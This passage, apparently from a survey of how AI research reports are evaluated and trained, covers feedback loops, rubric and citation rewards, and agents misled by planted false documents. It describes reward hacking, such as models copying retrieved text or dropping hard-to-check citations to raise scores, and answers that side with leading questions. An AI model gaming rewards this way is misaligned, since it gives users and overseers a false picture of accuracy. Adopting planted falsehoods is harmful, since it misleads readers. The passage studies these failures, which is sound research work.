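In question answering, the evaluator had the question and lacked only the background passage, as many deployed evaluators do. Gemini's source-blind feedback did not do detectably more harm than the bare request, and the gain from its informed feedback was small enough to be noise.

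In arithmetic, the bare request was the most harmful, leading the writer to spoil 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a writer can recheck a format against the instruction but has nothing new to consult for a finished calculation, so the request mainly encourages it to change the answer. They did not test this explanation.

Haiku's informed feedback helped on all three tasks, and two further runs gave gains each time. It beat the perfect report on question answering and arithmetic, where that report indicated only that the answer was wrong, while Haiku could also explain the mistake. Its lead over the bare request on instruction following is less certain, because the bare request gained 5.9 points in the first round on the 300-response subset. The Haiku runs were not among the planned experiments, but they show that access to the source helps only if the evaluator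 uses it well.

### Why precision matters in a loop

Let $\pi$ be the evaluator's precision. Suppose the writer repairs an error with probability $a$ after a justified complaint, and spoils correct text with probability $d$ after a false alarm. The expected net gain per complaint is

$$\pi a - (1-\pi)d,$$

which is positive only if

$$\pi > \frac{d}{a+d}.$$

With invented values of $a = 0.6$ and $d = 0.5$, precision has to exceed about 45%. In the opening example, 15 of the evaluator's 25 complaints were justified, so a writer who acted on all of them would repair nine claims and spoil five. On the report with only four wrong claims, 12 of the evaluator's 15 complaints were false alarms, so the writer would repair about two claims and spoil six.

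An evaluator with constant error rates therefore becomes less useful as the draft improves. This makes a fixed number of revision rounds risky, even if the first round helps.

Kumar and colleagues' results broadly fit this account. On the 300-response subset, they varied the form of the informed evaluator's report. Scores rose by 5.9 points when the evaluator wrote free text, but by only 1.3 when it listed the constraints it judged unmet. The list wrongly included 60.5% of the constraints that the response had met, while the free text wrongly reported 51.9% of them as unmet. A score from 1 to 5 led to a gain of 3.6 points, less than the gain from the bare request.

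They noticed this pattern only after their original prediction had failed. They then predicted it for the other two tasks and found it, but each test ranked only three kinds of feedback, one of them perfect, so the predicted order would occur by chance one time in six. Fewer false alarms also did not always lead to better revisions. Asking the evaluator whether the response met every constraint, instead of whether it was good, reduced false alarms on satisfied constraints from 55.3% to 40.5% but did not improve the revised responses.

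Having the writer act only on the source-blind evaluator's most serious complaint reduced the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8. Showing the evaluator more of the requirements worked better. The pass rate fell by 12.0 points when the evaluator saw none of them, but rose by 4.2 when it saw a random 63%, nearly as much as when it saw all of them.

### Revising full research reports

The responses in these loops were short, and a program could check the result. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* tested five deep research agents on long reports. For each report, a language model found a rubric criterion that the report had not fully met and turned it into a user's request. The agents satisfied more than 90% of the requests, but on average they also worsened the report's coverage of 31% of the criteria it had at least partly covered before. A language model scored the coverage, so some of this apparent damage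 may be scoring noise.

Most of the requests in this experiment concerned real gaps, so false alarms can't explain most of the damage. The damage resembles the 146 constraints that Kumar and colleagues' writer broke even though no complaints were about them. Feedback with few false alarms is worth following, but acting on it can still damage the rest of the report.

The way an agent revises may be a larger problem. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) reports that LangChain's open agent plans, searches and rewrites the whole report on every turn. In tests of five agents, a version of this agent damaged the most existing material, at 38.6%. A writer built this way could correct the bus figure when asked but drop the section on charging stations.

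Citations also got worse. After a request for content, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 10 to 17 percentage points in reports from OpenAI's agent, depending on the dataset. Perplexity's agent did worst when it was told only to reflect on its report and revise it. In 68% of those cases, the new version had no citations.

Over several rounds, the agents also undid some of their earlier corrections. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of the requests after the first revision, but its fourth version of the report satisfied only 66% of all the requests made up to that point. The agents did better when given several requests at once than when given one, because they covered more of the missing material and damaged less of the rest.

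The researchers then gave the revision to a separate model with a search tool. For OpenAI's reports, this reduced the damage to existing criteria from 29.6% to 10.7% and turned a loss of coverage into a gain. But the share of cited claims with support fell by 30.4 points, compared with 22.2 when the original agent made the revision. A builder who measured only coverage would have missed this drop. The citation check has to run again on the whole report after every revision, not just on the sentences that drew complaints.

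These experiments used feedback about missing content, not reports from an evaluator that had checked the sources, so they don't show how much a source-informed evaluator would improve a long report compared with a source-blind one. The best evidence on that comparison still comes from Kumar and colleagues' short tasks.

### Rubrics written from searched evidence

Training repeats the loop thousands of times and changes the writing model instead of the draft. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to write cited research answers, using rubrics that a language model built from search results.

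Before training, a program searched the web for each question and gave the results to GPT-4.1, which wrote a list of criteria. During training, the model produced several answers to the same question. GPT-4.1 compared them, along with the pages they had retrieved, and added criteria for useful new facts or undesirable behaviour. The program dropped criteria on which all the answers scored the same, since these could not show which answer was better, and kept those on which the answers differed most. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each criterion. The rubric score for answer $y$ to question $x$ was

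$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_{k:w_k>0} w_k},$$

where $g_k$ is a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Criteria with negative weights penalise faults.

Like nuggets that a model takes from documents, this rubric is only partly external, and some of the pages behind it come from the writer's own searches. To find out what the initial search added, Shao and colleagues trained versions of the model for 500 steps with different fixed rubrics:

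| Rubric used in training | Scientific literature | Health | Research questions | General research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Written without search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Search-based rubrics had the best average by only 1.1 points and were slightly behind on the scientific literature benchmark. All the large gains were on that benchmark, as expected, since these runs trained only on questions about scientific literature. On the other three benchmarks, search-based rubrics were better mainly because they hurt performance less. Updating the rubric during longer training improved results by up to two points.

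Training with a weaker evaluator still produced most of the improvement. When Qwen3-8B, the model the writer was trained from, both wrote and graded the rubrics, the writer's average score rose from 53.9 to 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. This suggests that retrieved evidence and comparisons between answers supply much of the useful signal. However, the benchmarks also use rubrics, so they favor a model trained to satisfy rubrics, and its higher scores may not mean that every claim it makes is true.

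### Rewarding the step that finds the evidence

A research agent may run a dozen searches before it answers. If training rewards only a correct answer, every search in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including the useless ones. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the step at which the agent first finds a piece of supporting evidence.

They generate each training question from a chain of known facts, which gives them a list of $K$ claims that the agent needs to find. After an attempt, an evaluator reads the retrieved material and identifies the earliest passage that explicitly supports each claim. If step $t$ is the first to support $n_t$ of the claims, its reward is

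$$r_t = \frac{n_t}{K}.$$

One question asks which journal published a writer's research, and the answer has to be worked out from clues about a concert tour and a film. The question has seven claims, such as the year the tour ended. The first search to find two of them gets 2/7 credit, and finding the same two again adds nothing. Earlier steps also get some credit for evidence found later, discounted by 5% per step.

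The training method then compares steps at which the agent had already found the same claims, because finding a new fact is harder at some stages than at others. If there are too few such steps, it compares steps at which the agent had found the same number of claims, or all the steps for the question. It adds the result, at half weight, to the ordinary reward for a correct final answer.

Adding the evidence reward raised average accuracy on five short-answer benchmarks by 5.0 points for a small model and 3.6 for a larger one, compared with rewarding only the answer. Much of the small model's gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 34.8% to 45.9%. Giving the evidence reward full weight reduced the small model's average from 32.3% to 29.7%, so an agent can collect evidence at the expense of answering the question. Luo and colleagues compared these weights on the same benchmarks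 they used for the main results, which probably makes the chosen weight look better than it is.

People reviewed the evaluator's verdicts on only 67 claims from ten attempts and agreed with 91.0% of its decisions about whether the evidence supported the claim. The 95% interval would be about 82% to 96% if the claims were independent, but claims from the same attempt probably aren't. Because many claims in a typical attempt have no support, an evaluator could also reach fairly high accuracy by rarely giving credit. The 91.0% figure doesn't show how often the evaluator gave credit for evidence that wasn't there.

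An agent could earn full credit for opening the official bus statistics and still misreport the figure as 40%. In Luo and colleagues' tests, checking the final answer reveals this kind of mistake, but a long report has no single answer to check.

### Citation rewards and factual accuracy

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) limits this risk by giving its citation-based reward only to attempts with a correct final answer. When Luo and colleagues compared this approach with their own, it raised average accuracy by 1.3 points for the small model and 1.8 for the larger one, though both models became less accurate on one of the five benchmarks. This is modest evidence that a citation reward can improve correctness when answers are also checked against a key.

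Reports rarely come with an answer key. The citation reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* is

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{F}_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}},$$

where $\bar{F}_1$ measures support and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ measures the form of the citations. Well-formatted citations can thus earn up to 40% of the reward without supporting anything. The evaluator's instructions also allow "fully supported" when the source contains most of the information in a statement, so the bus sentence could get full marks.

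Shao and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a citation reward on long answers. They split one training run into two branches, used the reward in only one, and got similar benchmark scores from both. This suggests that the rubric produced most of the improvement, but the scores don't show which branch made more true claims. On 47 expert questions about genetic diseases, their finished model was competitive with systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini in how well its citations supported its claims, but those systems recovered more of the correct facts.

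Models can also learn to earn citation rewards cheaply. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word, which makes nearly every citation accurate without any analysis, and they use negative criteria to discourage it. The choice of denominator creates another opening. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* uses two measures:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{claims with citations}}, \qquad \text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

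On one dataset, the first reports from OpenAI's agent scored 63.6% for faithfulness and only 28.8% for groundedness, because many claims had no citation. A model trained on faithfulness alone could raise its score by removing the citation from any claim that might fail the check. Scoring groundedness as well would prevent this, but the model could still raise its score by leaving out facts that are hard to source. Only a test of coverage, such as a list of nuggets, would penalise those omissions.

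## What happens when sources are misleading, missing or weak

Most of the checks and rewards described so far assume that the sources are true and that the evaluator can open them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* measures how research agents handle false sources. The researchers paired each of 100 research tasks with a conclusion they had confirmed to be false by checking it by hand against authoritative sources. One credits a chemistry program with a feature that does not exist. They then added documents supporting the false conclusion to the material the agent could retrieve, and counted the reports that endorsed it, excluding those that only mentioned it or called it uncertain. A language model classified the reports and agreed with human labels on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

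### One false document is often enough

The main experiment combined two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each. Without the false documents, none of the six combinations reached the false conclusions. With one false document, they endorsed the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average. The average was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five.

A false document does harm only if the agent retrieves it and then adopts its conclusion. If $R$ is the share of tasks in which the agent retrieves at least one false document, and $A$ is the share of those tasks in which it adopts the conclusion, the overall rate is

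$$F = R \times A.$$

WebThinker with Qwen3.5 retrieved false documents in 98% of tasks and adopted their conclusion in 51% of those, or 50% of all tasks. DeerFlow with Intern-S1-Pro retrieved them in 94% of tasks and adopted their conclusion in 81% of those, or 76% of all tasks. The other four combinations of system and model had adoption rates between these two.

Documents at the top of the search results had barely more effect than documents at the bottom (66.2% against 64.5%). Timing mattered much more. The share of reports endorsing the conclusion was 40.5% when the false documents turned up in the agent's first search, and 85.5% when they turned up after the last search, just before the agent wrote the report. Later searches probably give an agent the chance to find something better. A revision loop could create the same danger if the evaluator sends the writer a new source shortly before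 the final draft, which leaves no time for research that could correct it. The experiment did not test this.

Documents that looked like academic papers misled 61.0% of reports, while those that looked like social media posts misled 37.5%. The study also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as files and could still search the web. The documents misled 54% of Gemini's reports when they seemed to come from a prestigious institution and 8% when they seemed to come from an obscure one. Repetition had a much larger effect on Gemini than on the open agents, as one document misled 27% of its reports and three misled 54%.

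Five language models with web search examined the documents one at a time, and the researchers kept only the 5,933 that all five classified as misleading. The models' perfect score on these documents therefore reflects the selection and is not a recognition rate. The researchers report no result for a checker without search and no false-alarm rate on genuine documents. A model may plausibly recognise a false document more easily in a separate check than in the middle of a long research job, but these results do not establish it.

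### How often ordinary search results do harm

Most search results are not deliberately false, so the harm from ordinary retrieval should be smaller. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 1,891 questions and claims, both without passages and with 5 to 100 retrieved ones. For every model, adding passages made fewer than 25% of the responses worse.

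The measure is lenient because it counts a response that is equally wrong both times as undamaged. The passages also came from Wikipedia and from collections supplied with the datasets, which contain few outright falsehoods. Cao and colleagues mention another test, RAGuard, which uses real misinformation from Reddit. Every system in that test did worse with the retrieved passages than without them.

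Results were weakest for long answers, which are still shorter than research reports. On a sample of 50 customer-support questions, Cao and colleagues increased the number of passages and checked whether each new answer was at least as good as all the earlier ones. This was true only about 47% of the time.

This study tests how models answer questions, and only one of its five datasets, with 191 scientific claims, resembles an evaluator's work. The models were generally robust on that dataset. An evaluator can also respond to irrelevant material differently from a model answering questions. For example, giving Kumar and colleagues' evaluator a source from the wrong item made it raise 69% more false alarms.

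### Scoring claims that the evaluator can't verify

Suppose that an evaluator checks a report with 100 claims. It finds support for 60, contradicts 10 and finds nothing about the other 30. It can count the missing ones as wrong or leave them out:

$$\frac{60}{100} = 60\%, \qquad \frac{60}{60+10} \approx 86\%, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{60+10}{100} = 70\%$$

Coverage is the share of claims on which the evaluator reached a verdict. The same report could fail an 80% threshold under one rule and pass it under the other.

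Each rule contains an assumption about the 30 missing claims. If a share $u$ of them is true, and the other verdicts are right, then the report's real accuracy is

$$\frac{60 + 30u}{100},$$

which lies between 60% and 90%. Counting the missing claims as wrong sets $u$ to 0. Leaving them out assumes that they are true as often as the claims the evaluator could check, so $u \approx 0.86$. To replace the assumption with an estimate, a person can check some of the 30. If 5 out of 10 turn out to be true, the best estimate for the whole report is 75%, though with a wide margin of error.

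Counting claims as wrong when the evaluator finds no evidence for them penalises reports on subjects with few accessible sources. A new finding may appear in only one paper, so it fails any rule that requires independent confirmation. If an article is behind a paywall, the evaluator may retrieve only a login page. An evaluator that searches in English may miss a town's bus statistics if the town publishes them only in Estonian. Reports on last week's events are also penalised because search engines need time to index new pages and the evaluator's model was trained before the events happened. Snippet checkers add to these errors because they tend to return "unsupported". A writing model trained with these penalties could learn to avoid such subjects and repeat what many websites already contain.

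Leaving the missing claims out removes this penalty, but the reader then bears the risk that those claims are false. The score of a report on recent events would depend mostly on its background facts, and its newest claims would go unchecked. The rule also rewards writers for being vague or inventing untraceable figures instead of giving precise ones that can be checked. If the writer in the example replaced the 10 contradicted claims with 10 that nobody can check, the score would rise from 86% to 100%, while coverage would fall from 70% to 60%. Publishing the coverage beside the score shows readers how much went unchecked.

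### Old, copied and one-sided sources

A genuine, available source can still mislead an evaluator. Suppose the statistics office first estimated that electric bus sales grew 25%, then revised the figure to 22%. An evaluator that finds the old page will pass a report that gives 25% and flag one that gives 22%.

Pages that copy one press release can mislead an evaluator in the same way that repetition misled Gemini.

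A one-sided choice of sources is harder to detect because every sentence in the report may be accurate. A report on electric buses could cite only the cities where they saved money and still pass a claim-by-claim check. Independent search helps less if the evaluator takes its search terms from the report, since a search for "electric buses saved money" will mostly find cities where they did.

After a company publishes a report, search engines index it and other websites quote it. An evaluator that later checks one of the report's claims, perhaps in an updated edition, may find these pages and treat them as independent confirmation.

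### Remedies and their costs

A dated snapshot of each page, saved as the writer saw it, lets an evaluator tell whether the writer misread the page or the page has since changed. The snapshot also remains available if the original disappears. Snapshots take up storage and sometimes require the publisher's permission. They also preserve outdated figures, so an evaluator still needs to check claims that may be out of date against the live page.

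Source-quality rules, such as preferring official statistics to trade websites, are easy to apply but tend to favour large, established, English-language publishers. They can also backfire if the evaluator judges quality by appearance. Gemini's 8% for obscure sources suggests that it filtered them quite well, but the same preference made it easy for documents with impressive institutional names to be accepted. A sounder rule would also require the evaluator to confirm that the named institution published the document.

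When several pages copy the same claim, the evaluator can follow links and attributions back to the page that first made it and count all the copies as one source. This takes several extra page visits per claim, and it fails when an article doesn't name its source. To avoid using the writer's own text as evidence, the evaluator can ignore the report and everything published after it, but then it also misses later corrections.

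An evaluator that answers "not enough evidence" avoids guessing, but someone else then has to check the claim. Specialists in *DeepFact* took about 25 minutes per claim. At that pace, a person would need about 12.5 hours to check the 30 claims in the example that lack evidence.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* tests several of these remedies together, using DeerFlow. One defence was an instruction to the writing agent to use primary sources, or independent ones that do not repeat the same unsupported claim, and to qualify or omit anything with weak, outdated or conflicting evidence. The other was a second agent, built on the same language model, which searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and then kept, corrected, qualified or removed that claim.

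| Defence | Reports endorsing the false conclusion (range over three models) |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to the writer | 37–57% |
| Recheck of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The defences helped every model, but some much more than others. With Intern-S1-Pro, the two defences together gave 62%, slightly worse than either one alone. The recheck searched the same collection as the writer, including the false documents, so the second agent could retrieve them again and accept them. An evaluator with independent search would have the same problem on the open web.

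The figures cover only false conclusions, so a defence could lower them by making the agent hedge everything. The results don't show how many true claims the agents weakened or removed. They also don't show which part of the instruction helped, since the researchers tested it as a whole.

Cao and colleagues tried a different safeguard, in which the model first answers from memory and then sees that draft along with the retrieved passages. This made the answers somewhat more stable, but it lowered the best performance of every model outside the Claude family because the models made less use of the passages. An evaluator with this safeguard would again be relying on the memory that outside evidence is supposed to correct.

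### Fact-checking beyond the citations

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, collected 900 reports from nine commercial research systems, mostly in August and September 2025. Their evaluator, an agent built on GPT-5-mini, extracts statements with checkable details such as numbers, dates or names. It searches the web for evidence on each statement, whether or not the report cites a source, then labels the statement right, wrong or unknown.

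The evaluator checked about 50,000 statements. The published score is the share labelled right, which counts every unknown against the report. Because Wang and colleagues also published the average number of statements with each label, it is possible to recalculate the scores with the unknowns left out:

| System | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Right, unknowns left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 95.5% |
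| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% | 91.4% |
| OpenAI | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3 | 72.4% | 9.0% | 16.9% | 89.0% |
| Doubao | 69.5% | 9.2% | 21.3% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4 | 61.8% | 11.5% | 26.7% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% | 79.9% |

(The published counts for Qwen3 add up to slightly less than its total.) Whether unknowns count as wrong hardly affects the ranking, since only two pairs of neighbouring systems change places, but it affects the scores a great deal. With a threshold of 80%, only Manus would pass if unknowns counted as wrong, while every system except Perplexity would pass if they did not.

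Every system had more unknown statements than wrong ones. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that weakly grounded claims are a greater risk than outright errors. But the evaluator may have marked some statements unknown only because it did not find the evidence within its limit of 30 steps. Wang and colleagues describe their tasks and sources as largely English-centric, so the share of unknowns could be quite different in other languages.

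To measure the evaluator's error rate, four experts labelled 80 statements, with "wrong" and "unknown" merged into one category. The evaluator's labels matched theirs on 73% of the statements. An expert assisted by GPT-5.2 then reviewed 20 of the disagreements and judged the evaluator correct in 70% of them. If those decisions and all the original agreements were correct, the evaluator was right about 90% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because the reviewer had help from another language model and nobody rechecked the statements where the experts and the evaluator had agreed.

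A separate evaluator scored the quality of the same reports without checking their facts, and it ranked the systems quite differently from the fact check. Claude came second in quality but second to last in its share of correct statements, while Manus came second to last in quality and first in correct statements. Gemini did well on both. A builder who picked a system by the quality score alone could easily have chosen one with two or three times as many wrong statements as another.

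### Whether the listed sources support the text

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, examined a report's own sources instead of searching for new ones. They put 303 questions to nine public search and research tools. For each answer, their program fills in two tables with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. In the first, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$. In the second, $S_{ij}$ is 1 if a language model decides that source $j$ supports statement $i$. Two of the measures are then

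$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}}.$$

A relevant statement counts as unsupported if its row in the second table contains only zeros. If the support exists but the footnote points elsewhere, the statement lowers citation accuracy without counting as unsupported. These were the results for the research modes in August 2025:

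| Tool | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about 30 statements and 6 citations, so a citation accuracy of 58% implies three or four accurate citations. But the evaluator classed only about seven statements as relevant and found 97.5% of those unsupported, so almost none of the relevant statements could have had an accurate citation. Most of the accurate citations must have been attached to statements it classed as irrelevant, a category meant mainly for introductions and closing remarks. Copilot's figures have the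 same problem, so there is little reason to trust the highest rates of unsupported statements.

The evaluator's error rate is also uncertain. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared its decisions with manual labels on 100 support checks and report a correlation of 0.62, but not an error rate. For yes-or-no labels, that correlation would mean the evaluator and the human labelers disagreed on 19% of the checks if each found support in half of them, but on about 7% if each found support in a tenth.

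The program excluded the roughly 15% of sources that were behind a paywall or unavailable. Citations to these sources therefore seem to be left out of the citation accuracy calculation, while statements with no other support would count as unsupported in the study's other measure.

The last column of the table covers one-sided answers, a fault that claim-by-claim checks miss. Many of the debate questions were leading, such as one about why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained statements on both sides. In the paper's example, GPT-5 supported whichever side the question suggested. A single opposing sentence was enough to pass, but more than half of the answers from each research mode failed. The test does not measure whether the attention each side gets matches the evidence.

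Medical answers can also have working links without being fully supported by their sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that a test called SourceCheckup found this even with models that retrieve their sources. The article distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. A small study in a different population may support a claim but still be a poor reason to change a patient's treatment.

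### The Deloitte report for the Australian government

Such faults also occur in paid reports. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The department published the report on 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, alerted the media to errors in it (Fortune, 2025).

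*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in \$440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) lists three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment in a report Deloitte wrote for a government department. In October, the department put a corrected version on its website, with more than a dozen false references and footnotes removed and several typing errors fixed. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars and later sent the department a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025).

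The news accounts don't describe how the firm used AI, so the case is no test of any particular research agent or evaluator. It does offer real faults on which to compare the checks:

| Fault | A check that should catch it | A check that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent academic works | Looking up each title in a suitable catalogue | Reading the report alone |
| Invented quotation | Searching the judgment for the exact words | Confirming that the judgment exists |
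| Typing errors | Reading the report alone | Comparing claims with sources |

The questioned references would have been hard to spot from the text alone. One of them, listed in a media enquiry that the department (DEWR) released, looks complete because it gives an author, title, publisher, year and page numbers. An evaluator that left out every source it could not open would have ignored these references and might have given the rest of the report a good score.

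But failing to find a work does not prove that it doesn't exist. The work here was supposedly a law book, and a catalogue of computer science papers would not list a real one either. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* faced the same difficulty when confirming its false conclusions. It accepted that something did not exist only when an authoritative record that should have listed it did not, and a failed web search was not enough. For a book, that record could be the publisher's list. An evaluator without access to such a record should return "not enough evidence" and ask the writer for a copy of the page.

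Even if every reference had been genuine and every quotation accurate, these checks would not have shown whether Deloitte's findings about the penalty system were right. Checking the findings would require the department's own records or an expert who knows how the system works.

The publication history also shows how a search for evidence can return the text being checked. The original version was on the government department's website from July until October. An evaluator that searched for one of the invented titles during that time could have found it there, in Deloitte's own report.
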